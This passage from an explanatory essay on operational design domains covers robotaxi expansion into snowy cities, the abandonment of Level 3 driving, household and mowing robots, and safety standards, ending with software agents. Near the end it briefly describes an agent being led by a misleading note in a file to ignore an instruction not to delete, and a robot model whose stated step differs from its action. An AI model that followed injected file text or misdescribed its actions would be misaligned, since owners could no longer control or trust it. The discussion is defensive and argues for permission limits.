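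The company could truthfully claim to have shown that its cars would be safer than human drivers over the year without having shown that they were safer on snow. To show that, if human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles on snow, the company needs 375,000 miles on snow without one. Waymo reported "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions in October 2025. It has tested through another winter since, but people were at the wheel for much of that driving and may have prevented crashes, so those miles are weaker evidence than driverless ones.

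Snow is only partly a new problem, though. A car that recognises pedestrians and understands right of way in Phoenix keeps most of that ability in Denver, but its stopping distance and the view from its sensors may change a lot. The company can test grip on a frozen track and sensors in a snow chamber, without repeating everything else. This works best when the effects of snow are separate, but they are often linked. For example, a snowbank that hides a lane marking may also force pedestrians to walk in the road. According to Hunt, Waymo is also learning how each city responds to snow, including how it maintains and closes its roads.

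Whether evidence from one place applies in another became a practical question in Denver, where the winter before Waymo's launch was warm and dry. In *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Waymo told Fish that whatever one vehicle learned, whether in a Minneapolis snowstorm or record cold in Florida, benefited the whole fleet. This is reasonable for ice on a windscreen or a snow-covered lane, which are much the same in Minneapolis and Denver, but less convincing for Denver's own ploughing, hills and drivers.

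There is good evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers in cities where they already operated. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. None of those cities has a winter like Denver's. The vehicle is also different, since Denver began with only the new Ojai van, which California did not approve for driverless service until November 2025. Scott Moura, a professor at Berkeley, said "we'll see" when KUNC asked about bad weather and roadworks in Denver, though he thought Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists was promising.

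A run of successful launches is some evidence that the next one will succeed, but how strong it is depends on the order in which the company enters cities. If the order were random, the chance that the eleventh city would be harder than all ten before it would be 1 in 11. Waymo began in warm cities and left the snowy ones until later, so its early successes are a poor guide to how difficult the later cities will be.

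### One system for every city

Tesla and Wayve, a London company, hope to expand to new cities with little or no engineering specific to each one. Each company trains a general driving model on recordings from many places, so that it can drive from what the vehicle's sensors detect without relying on a detailed map of each city. A model that has learned what junctions have in common should be able to handle one it has never seen.

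Waymo also says it is building one system for all conditions, and that the software that drives in foggy San Francisco can drive in snowy Denver. So the disagreement is largely about how much checking a company should do before it removes the human.

Tesla's strongest argument is the amount of driving its customers do with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). They take it to far more places than a test fleet could, so a fault that occurs only in one town has a chance to show up in the data. But a human supervised all of that driving, so Tesla has to estimate what would have happened without the driver, and its conclusion about safety can change tenfold with that estimate. For example, if drivers intervene once every 1,000 miles and one intervention in 100 prevents a crash, the system on its own would crash every 100,000 miles. If only one intervention in 1,000 prevents a crash, it would crash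 every million miles.

Tesla's driverless service has been much more limited than its approach would suggest. In 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said it would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). By September 2026, Tesla offered driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). All six cities are in Texas or Florida, where snow is rare.

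Tesla started in Austin much as Waymo does. When it opened the service to invited riders in June 2025, it used a geofence, closed overnight and warned that bad weather could interrupt rides. It also put an employee in the car. That November, according to Insurance Journal, Tesla still had a monitor in the passenger seat on city streets and in the driver's seat on highway routes, so it supervised faster roads more closely. Tesla imposed these limits even though its customers were using the supervised version of its driving system across the country.

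In September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, to the Austin service. Forty-five Cybercabs were registered in Texas. Federal regulators began examining how Tesla had certified the car. NDTV's *Tesla Cybercab Robotaxi Begins Operations As US Regulators Open Safety Probe* notes that further expansion depends on each jurisdiction's rules as well as Tesla's readiness.

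So far Tesla has not shown that broad training data lets a company skip the gradual release, though its record doesn't refute the generalist approach. Its expansion to six cities in little more than a year was faster than Waymo's early growth, and permits and a shortage of vehicles can slow a company even if its software is ready. A general model may drive well in a new city on the first day, but the company would still need evidence of that before removing the driver. In Britain, Wayve would also need an authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act.

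### Level 3 systems that were too narrow to sell

Starting with a narrow domain and widening it is a sensible engineering plan, but it requires customers who will pay for the narrow version. Carmakers had difficulty finding such customers at Level 3, where the driver can look away until the car signals the driver to take over.

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for €5,000 before tax on the S-Class, according to Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022). An American version followed in 2023 and let drivers look away from the road on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour (64 kilometres per hour). It cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to Jacobs' *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. An owner who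 spent 25 hours a year in suitable traffic jams would have paid $100 for each hour of use, excluding the hardware.

Mercedes raised the maximum speed in its German domain from 60 to 95 kilometres per hour, but the car still needed good weather and a vehicle ahead to follow. The computer lacked the processing power for even another 5 kilometres per hour, according to *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* in auto motor und sport. More testing could not have enlarged the domain further, because that required a different car.

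In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, and the revised EQS, its electric counterpart, also lacks it. A few months later BMW dropped its own system, Personal Pilot L3, from the 7 Series. That system worked at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, but not in roadworks, rain or wintry conditions below 3 °C. It cost €5,110 in Germany, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), and BMW's head of development said there was too little demand to make a profit. Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

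The narrow domains were only part of the problem. S&P Global (2026) also blames expensive sensors, the cost of validation, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while the system is driving. Mercedes told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system in the United States is a complex, state-by-state process. It had also ended its contract with its supplier of lidar, the laser sensor. But these problems would have mattered less if owners could have used the systems for more of their driving. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that Jörg Burzer, the technology chief at Mercedes, conceded in November 2026 that the company had been too early, and said that "you have to work on what the customer really wants".

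Both companies replaced Level 3 with Level 2 systems that work in many more places. The new Mercedes system steers through city junctions as well as along motorways. In the United States it costs $3,950 for three years on the CLA, a smaller model, according to *Mercedes macht wohl Pause mit Fahrassistenz nach Level 3* (2026). That is about half the price of a three-year Drive Pilot subscription. Drive Pilot's domain excluded most unfamiliar situations, so the driver could watch a film in a traffic jam. The new system can have a wider domain because the driver has to watch the road everywhere, catch the system's mistakes and deal with any situation it can't handle.

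Sources differ on whether Mercedes will return to Level 3. Perez reports that the company plans to go straight to Level 4, but Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* describes a new version of Drive Pilot, still in development, that would work at up to 130 kilometres per hour and in more kinds of weather. Mercedes has not set a date. S&P Global expects Level 3 to remain a small market until at least 2030.

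Despite these failures, a narrow domain can be large enough to sell. An airport shuttle covers even less ground than Drive Pilot did, but its passengers' whole trip is inside the domain. A car owner pays for the equipment all year but can use it only when the road, traffic, speed and weather are all suitable. For a product like that, how often the excluded conditions interrupt a trip matters more than which conditions they are.

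### Whether a service has to work in bad weather

Bad weather interrupts robotaxis too. By late May 2026, Waymo had halted service in five of its 11 cities because of flood risk. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said a pause was the right decision in the short term. He argued that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because "the world also needs to function in inclement weather".

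Whether he is right depends partly on how much a city relies on the service. If robotaxis account for 2 per cent of trips, buses and human drivers can probably carry their passengers on a stormy day. At 40 per cent they could not, and few people would remain taxi drivers just to work ten snowy days a year. Some passengers have no good alternative even now. Waymo's announcement for Dallas quotes the head of a Texas epilepsy charity on how much the service helps people whose medical conditions limit their ability to drive. These people also need to get to appointments in bad weather.

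However, every form of transport stops in some conditions. Airports close in blizzards and ferries stay in port during storms, and people plan around these interruptions. A careful human driver would not enter a flooded underpass either. Smith's argument is much stronger for ordinary rain and snow than for the worst few days of the year, and it hardly applies to a shuttle on a campus where people can walk instead.

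Rare weather also takes longer to add to a domain. In a city with four snowy days a year, a fleet of 200 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need nearly five years to drive the 375,000 miles on snow in the earlier example. In a city with 40 snowy days, it could do so in one winter. Smith expects Waymo to need a lot more driving in such conditions, possibly with people supervising or at the wheel, and it makes sense to do most of it in cities where bad weather is common. A service that stops for snow is also least useful in those cities. A company in a city with four snowy days can reasonably keep its cars in the depot when it snows until it has evidence from somewhere colder.

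## Household robots and other general-purpose agents

Most robots today work in places that people have simplified for them. About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and many of them stand behind a fence. Homes are much harder to simplify. A household robot meets its most difficult situations inside the home, so its maker can't exclude them by restricting where it operates. Makers instead limit what the robot may do, or train it to cope with homes it has never seen.

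### Fences, warehouse floors and no-go zones

An industrial robot arm in a fenced cell has one of the simplest domains. Parts reach it in a fixed position, and it repeats a fixed set of movements. A switch on the gate stops the arm when somebody enters, so it doesn't need to recognise people, just as the airport shuttle doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

Warehouses apply the same idea to mobile robots. In a common arrangement, low wheeled robots carry shelves across a floor closed to people, while workers pick goods at stations around the edge. If a box falls, the control system stops nearby robots before a worker walks in to fetch it. According to *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's paper on its household model, even methods that generalise weakly can do very well if the robot stays in one building and the objects and their positions are known beforehand.

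Factories can restrict humanoid robots in the same way. For ten months in 2025, a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure placed sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for the pilot, and the robot did a single job in a prepared area, although a robot with legs could in principle work throughout a factory.

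Robot vacuum cleaners brought geofences into the home. The owner draws a no-go zone on a map in a phone app, and the vacuum plans its route around that zone. To do this, the vacuum has to track its own position, but it doesn't need the owner's reason for closing off the area. Sensors on its underside stop it at the top of the stairs.

A robot vacuum's no-go zones exclude only hazards that stay in one place and that the owner remembers to mark. A sock, a charging cable or a dog's mess can turn up anywhere the vacuum is allowed to go. The vacuum may jam on the cable or spread the mess through the house, but it is unlikely to injure anybody, more because it is light and slow and has no arms than because of its no-go zones.

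### Robot mowers and hedgehogs

A robot mower is also slow, but it has blades. A boundary wire or satellite positioning keeps the mower on the lawn but doesn't stop animals from entering. Hedgehogs are especially vulnerable because they tend to curl up when threatened instead of running away.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models of robotic mower on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They ran each mower at one hedgehog from each of four weight classes, in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. The mowers failed to detect dependent young under 200 grams even on contact, although some passed over them without visible damage because the animals were smaller than the cutting height.

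Results varied for larger hedgehogs. Some mowers turned away after a nudge. Others drove up onto the animal, which lifted the front of the mower and stopped the blades. Others kept cutting, causing injuries that ranged from small punctures to a partial decapitation.

Mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, did significantly less damage, as did mowers with skid plates or front-wheel drive. The analysis treated the 12 tests of each mower as independent, and only five models had fixed blades, so the evidence for any one feature is weaker than the statistics suggest. But it makes sense that pivoting blades would help, since they fold whether or not the mower recognises what it has hit.

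The tests show that an owner could not rely on these models to notice a hedgehog in time. They don't measure how often mowers injure living hedgehogs, because the team used dead ones, which can't react, ran the tests in daylight, and aimed the mowers at the animals. A follow-up study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)*, covered 19 models and proposed a standard safety test, which could lead to a label for buyers.

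Hedgehogs are active mainly between dusk and dawn, so switching robot mowers off at night prevents most encounters without better sensors. Cologne, Leipzig and Munich have banned robot mowing at night, and German mayors have called for a national ban, according to Antena 3's *Primarii germani cer interzicerea pe timpul nopții a roboților de tuns iarba*. A proposed rule for all of Bavaria failed to win support, according to TSN's *В одной из стран призывают запретить косить траву*.

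Other authorities leave the decision to owners. In September 2026 the district of Ludwigsburg, near Stuttgart, asked owners to switch their mowers off in the evening, at night and at twilight, according to Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *Landratsamt Ludwigsburg* (2026). In November the government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposed a night ban and favoured public information and more natural gardens. The cantonal parliament makes the final decision, according to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026).

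The mower could also enforce this limit itself, because it has a clock and software can calculate the time of sunset from the date and the mower's location. A fixed ban from eight in the evening to six in the morning would be simpler, but it would miss dusk in late September, when the sun sets at around seven in Germany. Either way, the restriction barely inconveniences the owner, because the mower can cut the grass during the day, whereas a robotaxi company that stopped at sunset would lose much of its business.

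### What a boundary around a home leaves inside

A city geofence is useful to a robotaxi company because it excludes much of what makes driving varied, such as other road layouts, signs and local customs. A household robot rarely leaves the house, so a boundary around the house mostly excludes places where it would never have gone, and the robot can still encounter a cluttered worktop, a visiting toddler or a cat inside.

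A map of a home also goes out of date faster than a map of a city, because people move chairs, leave suitcases in the hall and put up Christmas trees. The walls stay where they are, but a robot that handles objects deals more with the chairs and suitcases.

Traffic rules such as lanes, signals and rights of way make people on streets somewhat predictable. Kitchens have no such rules, so a person may reach across a robot's arm for the salt, and a child may climb onto the robot.

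Preparing for one home also does little to prepare for the next. A robotaxi company can survey a city once and use the results in a thousand cars, but a robot maker with a thousand customers has a thousand small domains, each with its own cupboards, crockery and habits. It can't afford to have engineers study each one for months. The robot can map the rooms itself when it arrives, but the map won't show which objects matter most to the residents, such as a mug that belonged to someone's late father.

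The owner of a household robot may also ask it to do anything, whereas a robotaxi passenger gives little more than a destination. "Get rid of those boxes" could mean flatten them, put them in the attic or take them to the neighbour. So the robot's makers have to specify which tasks it may do as well as the conditions in which it may do them.

### A domain for "tidy the kitchen"

A maker could try to write a domain for this one request using carmakers' method. The first lines are easy to write. The robot may work in the kitchen as far as the doorway, between ten and four, with the lights on, the floor dry and nobody else in the room. It may handle crockery, cutlery and food packaging. The table shows how fully the maker can list each condition, and how well the robot can sense and enforce it.

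| Condition | Can the maker list it? | Can the robot sense it? | Can the robot enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room and hours | Yes | Yes, with a map and a clock | Yes |
| Enough light | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dry floor | Yes | Partly, since clear water is hard to see | Only where it detects the water |
| No people or pets | Yes | Mostly, but a child may be behind the counter | It can stop, but it can't keep them out |
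| Permitted objects | Only as broad kinds | Partly | It can refuse whatever it recognises as forbidden |
| Condition of each object: hot, cracked, full | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| What this household counts as tidy | No | No | No |

The most valuable line is the one about people and pets. If the robot works only while everyone is out, it can still break plates or flood the floor, but it can't hurt anyone directly. Like a ban on roads with pedestrians, this limit removes a whole class of surprises. It also makes the robot useless to anyone who wants help while at home, including many elderly and disabled people. Somebody may come back early, so the robot still has to detect a person at the door and stop.

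The lower rows are harder to specify. The category "drinking glass" doesn't tell the robot whether the glass on the worktop is cracked or holds somebody's contact lenses. A robot that empties the lenses into the sink is still in a permitted room, at a permitted time, handling a permitted object. Adding "no glasses with contact lenses in them" to the specification would prevent this accident, but not accidents involving other unlisted attributes.

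By default, a household robot could handle only the objects that the household has shown it and approved. If there are 40 loose objects in the kitchen and the robot recognises 25 of them as approved, it puts away those 25 and leaves the other 15 on the worktop. This is safer, but the 15 are likely to be the awkward things that the owner most wanted help with.

The last row isn't really a condition, because households differ on what counts as tidy. One keeps bread on the worktop, while another regards it as mess. The robot can ask or learn from corrections, but it can't determine from sensor readings alone when the kitchen is tidy. Some mistakes will also do harm only later. If a robot moves a bottle of bleach from the floor to the shelf beside the juice, the room may look tidier, but someone could later mistake the bleach for a drink.

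Stopping is also more complicated for a robot than for a car. A parked car is usually stable, but a robot that freezes may be holding a pan of hot oil or have left the tap running. The minimal risk condition therefore depends on what the robot was doing, and reaching it may require finishing part of the task, such as putting the pan down on something that won't burn.

### Limiting actions instead of surroundings

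A maker that can't control what is in a kitchen can still limit the robot's force, speed and tools. A cap on force applies whether the arm hits a cupboard, a person or something the maker didn't anticipate. Like a fence, the cap doesn't require the robot to recognise what it has hit.

Speed and payload limits cover different dangers. An arm with a moving mass of 3 kilograms, travelling at half a metre per second, has a kinetic energy of about 0.4 joules, so a bump will probably do little harm. If the same arm drops a 2-kilogram pan from a height of 1.2 metres, the pan lands with about 24 joules, some 60 times as much. A speed limit doesn't reduce the energy of a falling pan, so the maker needs a payload limit as well. A 300-gram cup falling from the same height lands with only about 3.5 joules.

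Sharp objects weaken the protection further. A force of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two bags of sugar, is harmless when spread over a square centimetre of padded finger. A knife edge that applies the same force over a square millimetre exerts 100 times the pressure. The maker can forbid knives, but the robot then has to recognise a knife, even one under a tea towel, so the protection again depends on perception.

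Limits on force and speed reduce the harm a household robot can cause through contact, but some of the worst kitchen accidents need almost no force. A robot could turn on a gas hob with a light twist of the knob, or gently put a plastic bowl on a hot plate. The maker also needs to limit the robot's tasks to reduce the harm from such mistakes.

An approved task list might include loading the dishwasher and wiping the table but leave out cooking. The robot's software has to decide whether each request matches a task on the list and refuse those that don't. "Warm up my lunch" is clearly cooking, but "Put this in the oven" might mean storage in a household that keeps its baking trays there.

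Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a model for household robots, generates a short text description of its next step, such as "pick up the pillow", before it produces the movements. A separate program could compare that description with a list and block any step that isn't on it. But the program would check only the description, and the model could output "pick up the cup" while the arm closes around a jar of pills. Limits built into the motors apply regardless of the description, but they also make the robot less useful, since a force limit that is safe for a toddler may be too low to open a stiff drawer.

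A maker can also have a person do the difficult parts through *teleoperation*, controlling the robot's movements from a distance. This gives the person more control than the remote assistance used for robotaxis. Market Business News reports that NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. 1X has been taking orders, with American deliveries due to start in 2026.

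Scheduling works for new situations the owner can foresee, such as the first time the robot unloads a new dishwasher, but it helps less when the robot has already picked up the glass with the contact lenses. Teleoperation also lets a stranger see into the home. Press reports at NEO's launch in October 2025 described limits for both problems. An operator could connect only with the owner's approval, owners could mark areas as off-limits, and the robot was not to handle hot, heavy or sharp things at first. The off-limits areas work like a vacuum's no-go zones, but the ban on hot and sharp things works only if the robot or its operator recognises them.

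### What the safety standards cover

Three ISO standards are relevant to a humanoid that might work in both factories and homes, and none of them fits it completely.

*ISO 10218* covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. Its 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with workers. One method in that guidance limits the force of any contact, with a different limit for each part of the body. For example, a robot may squeeze a hand with up to 140 newtons and a face with up to 65. These figures apply to adult workers, so a maker could not adopt them unchanged for a home with small children.

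Another method is to keep a minimum distance between robot and person that covers how far both can move before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 to brake, the person covers 0.8 metres and the robot about 0.3. The minimum distance is therefore about 1.1 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error. This is practical on a factory floor, but in a small kitchen two people at the worktop would keep the robot stopped most of the time.

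*ISO 13482*, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, and where appropriate extends protection to pets and property. It requires makers to assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them through design, for example by limiting the robot's speed, force and operating space. The procedure is sound, but it leaves the maker of a general-purpose robot to decide what the intended use is. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly.

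*ISO 25785-1*, which was still a working draft in 2025, deals with robots that must balance actively. A factory emergency stop usually cuts the power to the motors. A fixed arm then stays where it is with its brakes on, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. It needs another way to reach a stable state, such as sitting down before the power is cut. The draft is for industrial robots, so a household humanoid would be outside its scope even though it has the same problem.

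### Robots trained for homes they have never seen

Several companies are training robots to handle variety instead of limiting what the robots can meet. They use training data so varied that a new home isn't very different from what the robot has already seen, much as Tesla and Wayve do with cities.

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence describe a model that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. They collected about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and labelled pictures from the web.

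The team then tried the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, as well as in mock kitchens and bedrooms. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Most of these tasks took two to five minutes.

To find out how much the number of homes mattered, the team trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places and tested them in the mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of places. With all 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

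This is the best evidence for the strategy. It suggests that after training on about a hundred homes, unfamiliar rooms were no longer the main reason for failure, at least on the four tasks compared. A maker may therefore not need to prepare the robot for each customer's home. But versions trained without the other training data did significantly worse, even when they had recordings from the test homes.

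The robots still made many mistakes. They failed with unfamiliar drawer handles, an arm could block the robot's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 83 per cent on cleaning tasks and 94 per cent when the robot had to move unfamiliar kinds of object into a drawer. These were different tasks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that unfamiliar objects are easier.

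Both rates are averages over individual steps, such as putting one cup in its place. If a chore has ten steps, and each succeeds 83 per cent of the time regardless of the others, the robot completes the chore about 16 per cent of the time. At 94 per cent per step, it completes the chore about 54 per cent of the time. Whether the lower rate is acceptable may depend on whether the owner is home to put away the cups the robot missed.

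A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor model in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. The model followed them much better than earlier models did. Across all the experiments, it often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot.

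Some of the "new" tasks may have been partly familiar to the model. It loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person talked it through each step. The company's robots had never recorded that task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other sources. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data, they can't definitively determine which tasks the model has effectively seen before. A maker who can't clearly separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones will find it hard to base a domain on the training data.

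Another experiment bears on safety, although the team presents it as a test of whether the model follows instructions. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The team asked for the reverse. Earlier models tended to stick to the trained pattern, while π0.7 was much better at putting the dishes in the rubbish as instructed. A robot that can only repeat its habits is limited in what it can be told to do. A robot without that limit needs another safeguard against harmful instructions, such as a child telling it to put a hamster in the dishwasher.

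In September 2026 Figure, the maker of the BMW robot, published a harder test. Its model Helix 2.5 controlled a humanoid that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the scoring rules. To tidy a living room, for instance, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, at no more than a minute per toy. It got no credit for completing part of a task, and the attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

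Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent. An otherwise identical model without the preliminary training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed about 9 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent experts had reviewed them.

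Figure counted only complete tasks, so its 56 per cent is more impressive than it looks beside the scores for π0.5. If the robot had to put away 14 toys and completed the task 56 per cent of the time, it would have succeeded with each toy about 96 per cent of the time. But completing 56 per cent of tasks is still not enough for a household, because an owner who asked for three chores a day would find about nine unfinished or badly done each week.

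A success rate is also a poor measure of danger, because a crooked towel and a collision with a child each count as one failure. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for cars, showing that a robot injures someone less than once in a million hours takes 3 million hours without an injury. If each of Figure's 420 attempts had lasted ten minutes, they would total 70 hours, and 70 hours without an injury would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one injury every 23 hours.

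This is why broad training doesn't replace limits on force and speed. The control system that Black and colleagues used for π0.5 had no separate collision detection, so avoiding obstacles depended on the model. That may be acceptable in a supervised experiment, but a product would need protection that still works when the model is wrong. The two approaches complement each other fairly well, since training can prepare a robot for the variety of homes while caps on the motors limit the harm from mistakes.

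General models are also likely to do much of their work in narrow domains. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other companies upload recordings from their own robots and adapt its latest models to their own applications (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A customer that adapts a model to one job in one building can still write a short list of the conditions it is meant to operate in.

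### Software agents

The same choice between limiting conditions and limiting actions comes up for AI systems without a body. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposed defining operational design domains for AI systems in general. She argued, much as Hawkins does for vehicles, that unless developers state where and how people will use a system, nobody can work out its hazards or judge whether the evidence for its safety is sufficient.

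Setting such limits in advance is feasible for a system with one job. A hospital could declare that its model summarises only English discharge letters of up to five pages, for adult patients, and that a doctor reads every summary. Software can check the language, the length and the patient's age, and the hospital can check whether doctors read the summaries.

The main objection to defining an operational design domain for a general-purpose model is that there is no natural list of conditions to put in it. The model works with whatever text, pictures and files people give it, and may write a poem, repair a database and answer a question about a rash within an hour. Developers can exclude subjects, but subjects overlap. For example, a request for a cake recipe is also a medical question if a guest has a nut allergy.

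One reply is to define a domain for each product instead of for the underlying model, as the hospital did. That works less well for an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software such as a browser or an email account. An agent with a browser can reach most of the web, so its surroundings vary even more than those of a robot in a kitchen.

Developers therefore rely on limiting actions here too, and the reliability of a limit depends heavily on how they impose it. A company that asks an agent to tidy a shared folder can instruct it not to delete anything, or can give it an account without permission to delete. The instruction works only if the agent interprets it correctly and follows it to the end of a long task, and a misleading note in one of the files might lead the agent to ignore it. With the restricted account, the server blocks the deletion whatever the agent has concluded.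 Super Cruise's lockout differs from Autopilot's manual in the same way.

Permissions also leave gaps, because they are usually much less specific than the intention behind them. An agent that can edit files but not delete them can still erase all the text in a contract. The company could close that gap by letting the agent work on a copy of the folder, but an employee would then have to read and approve the changes.
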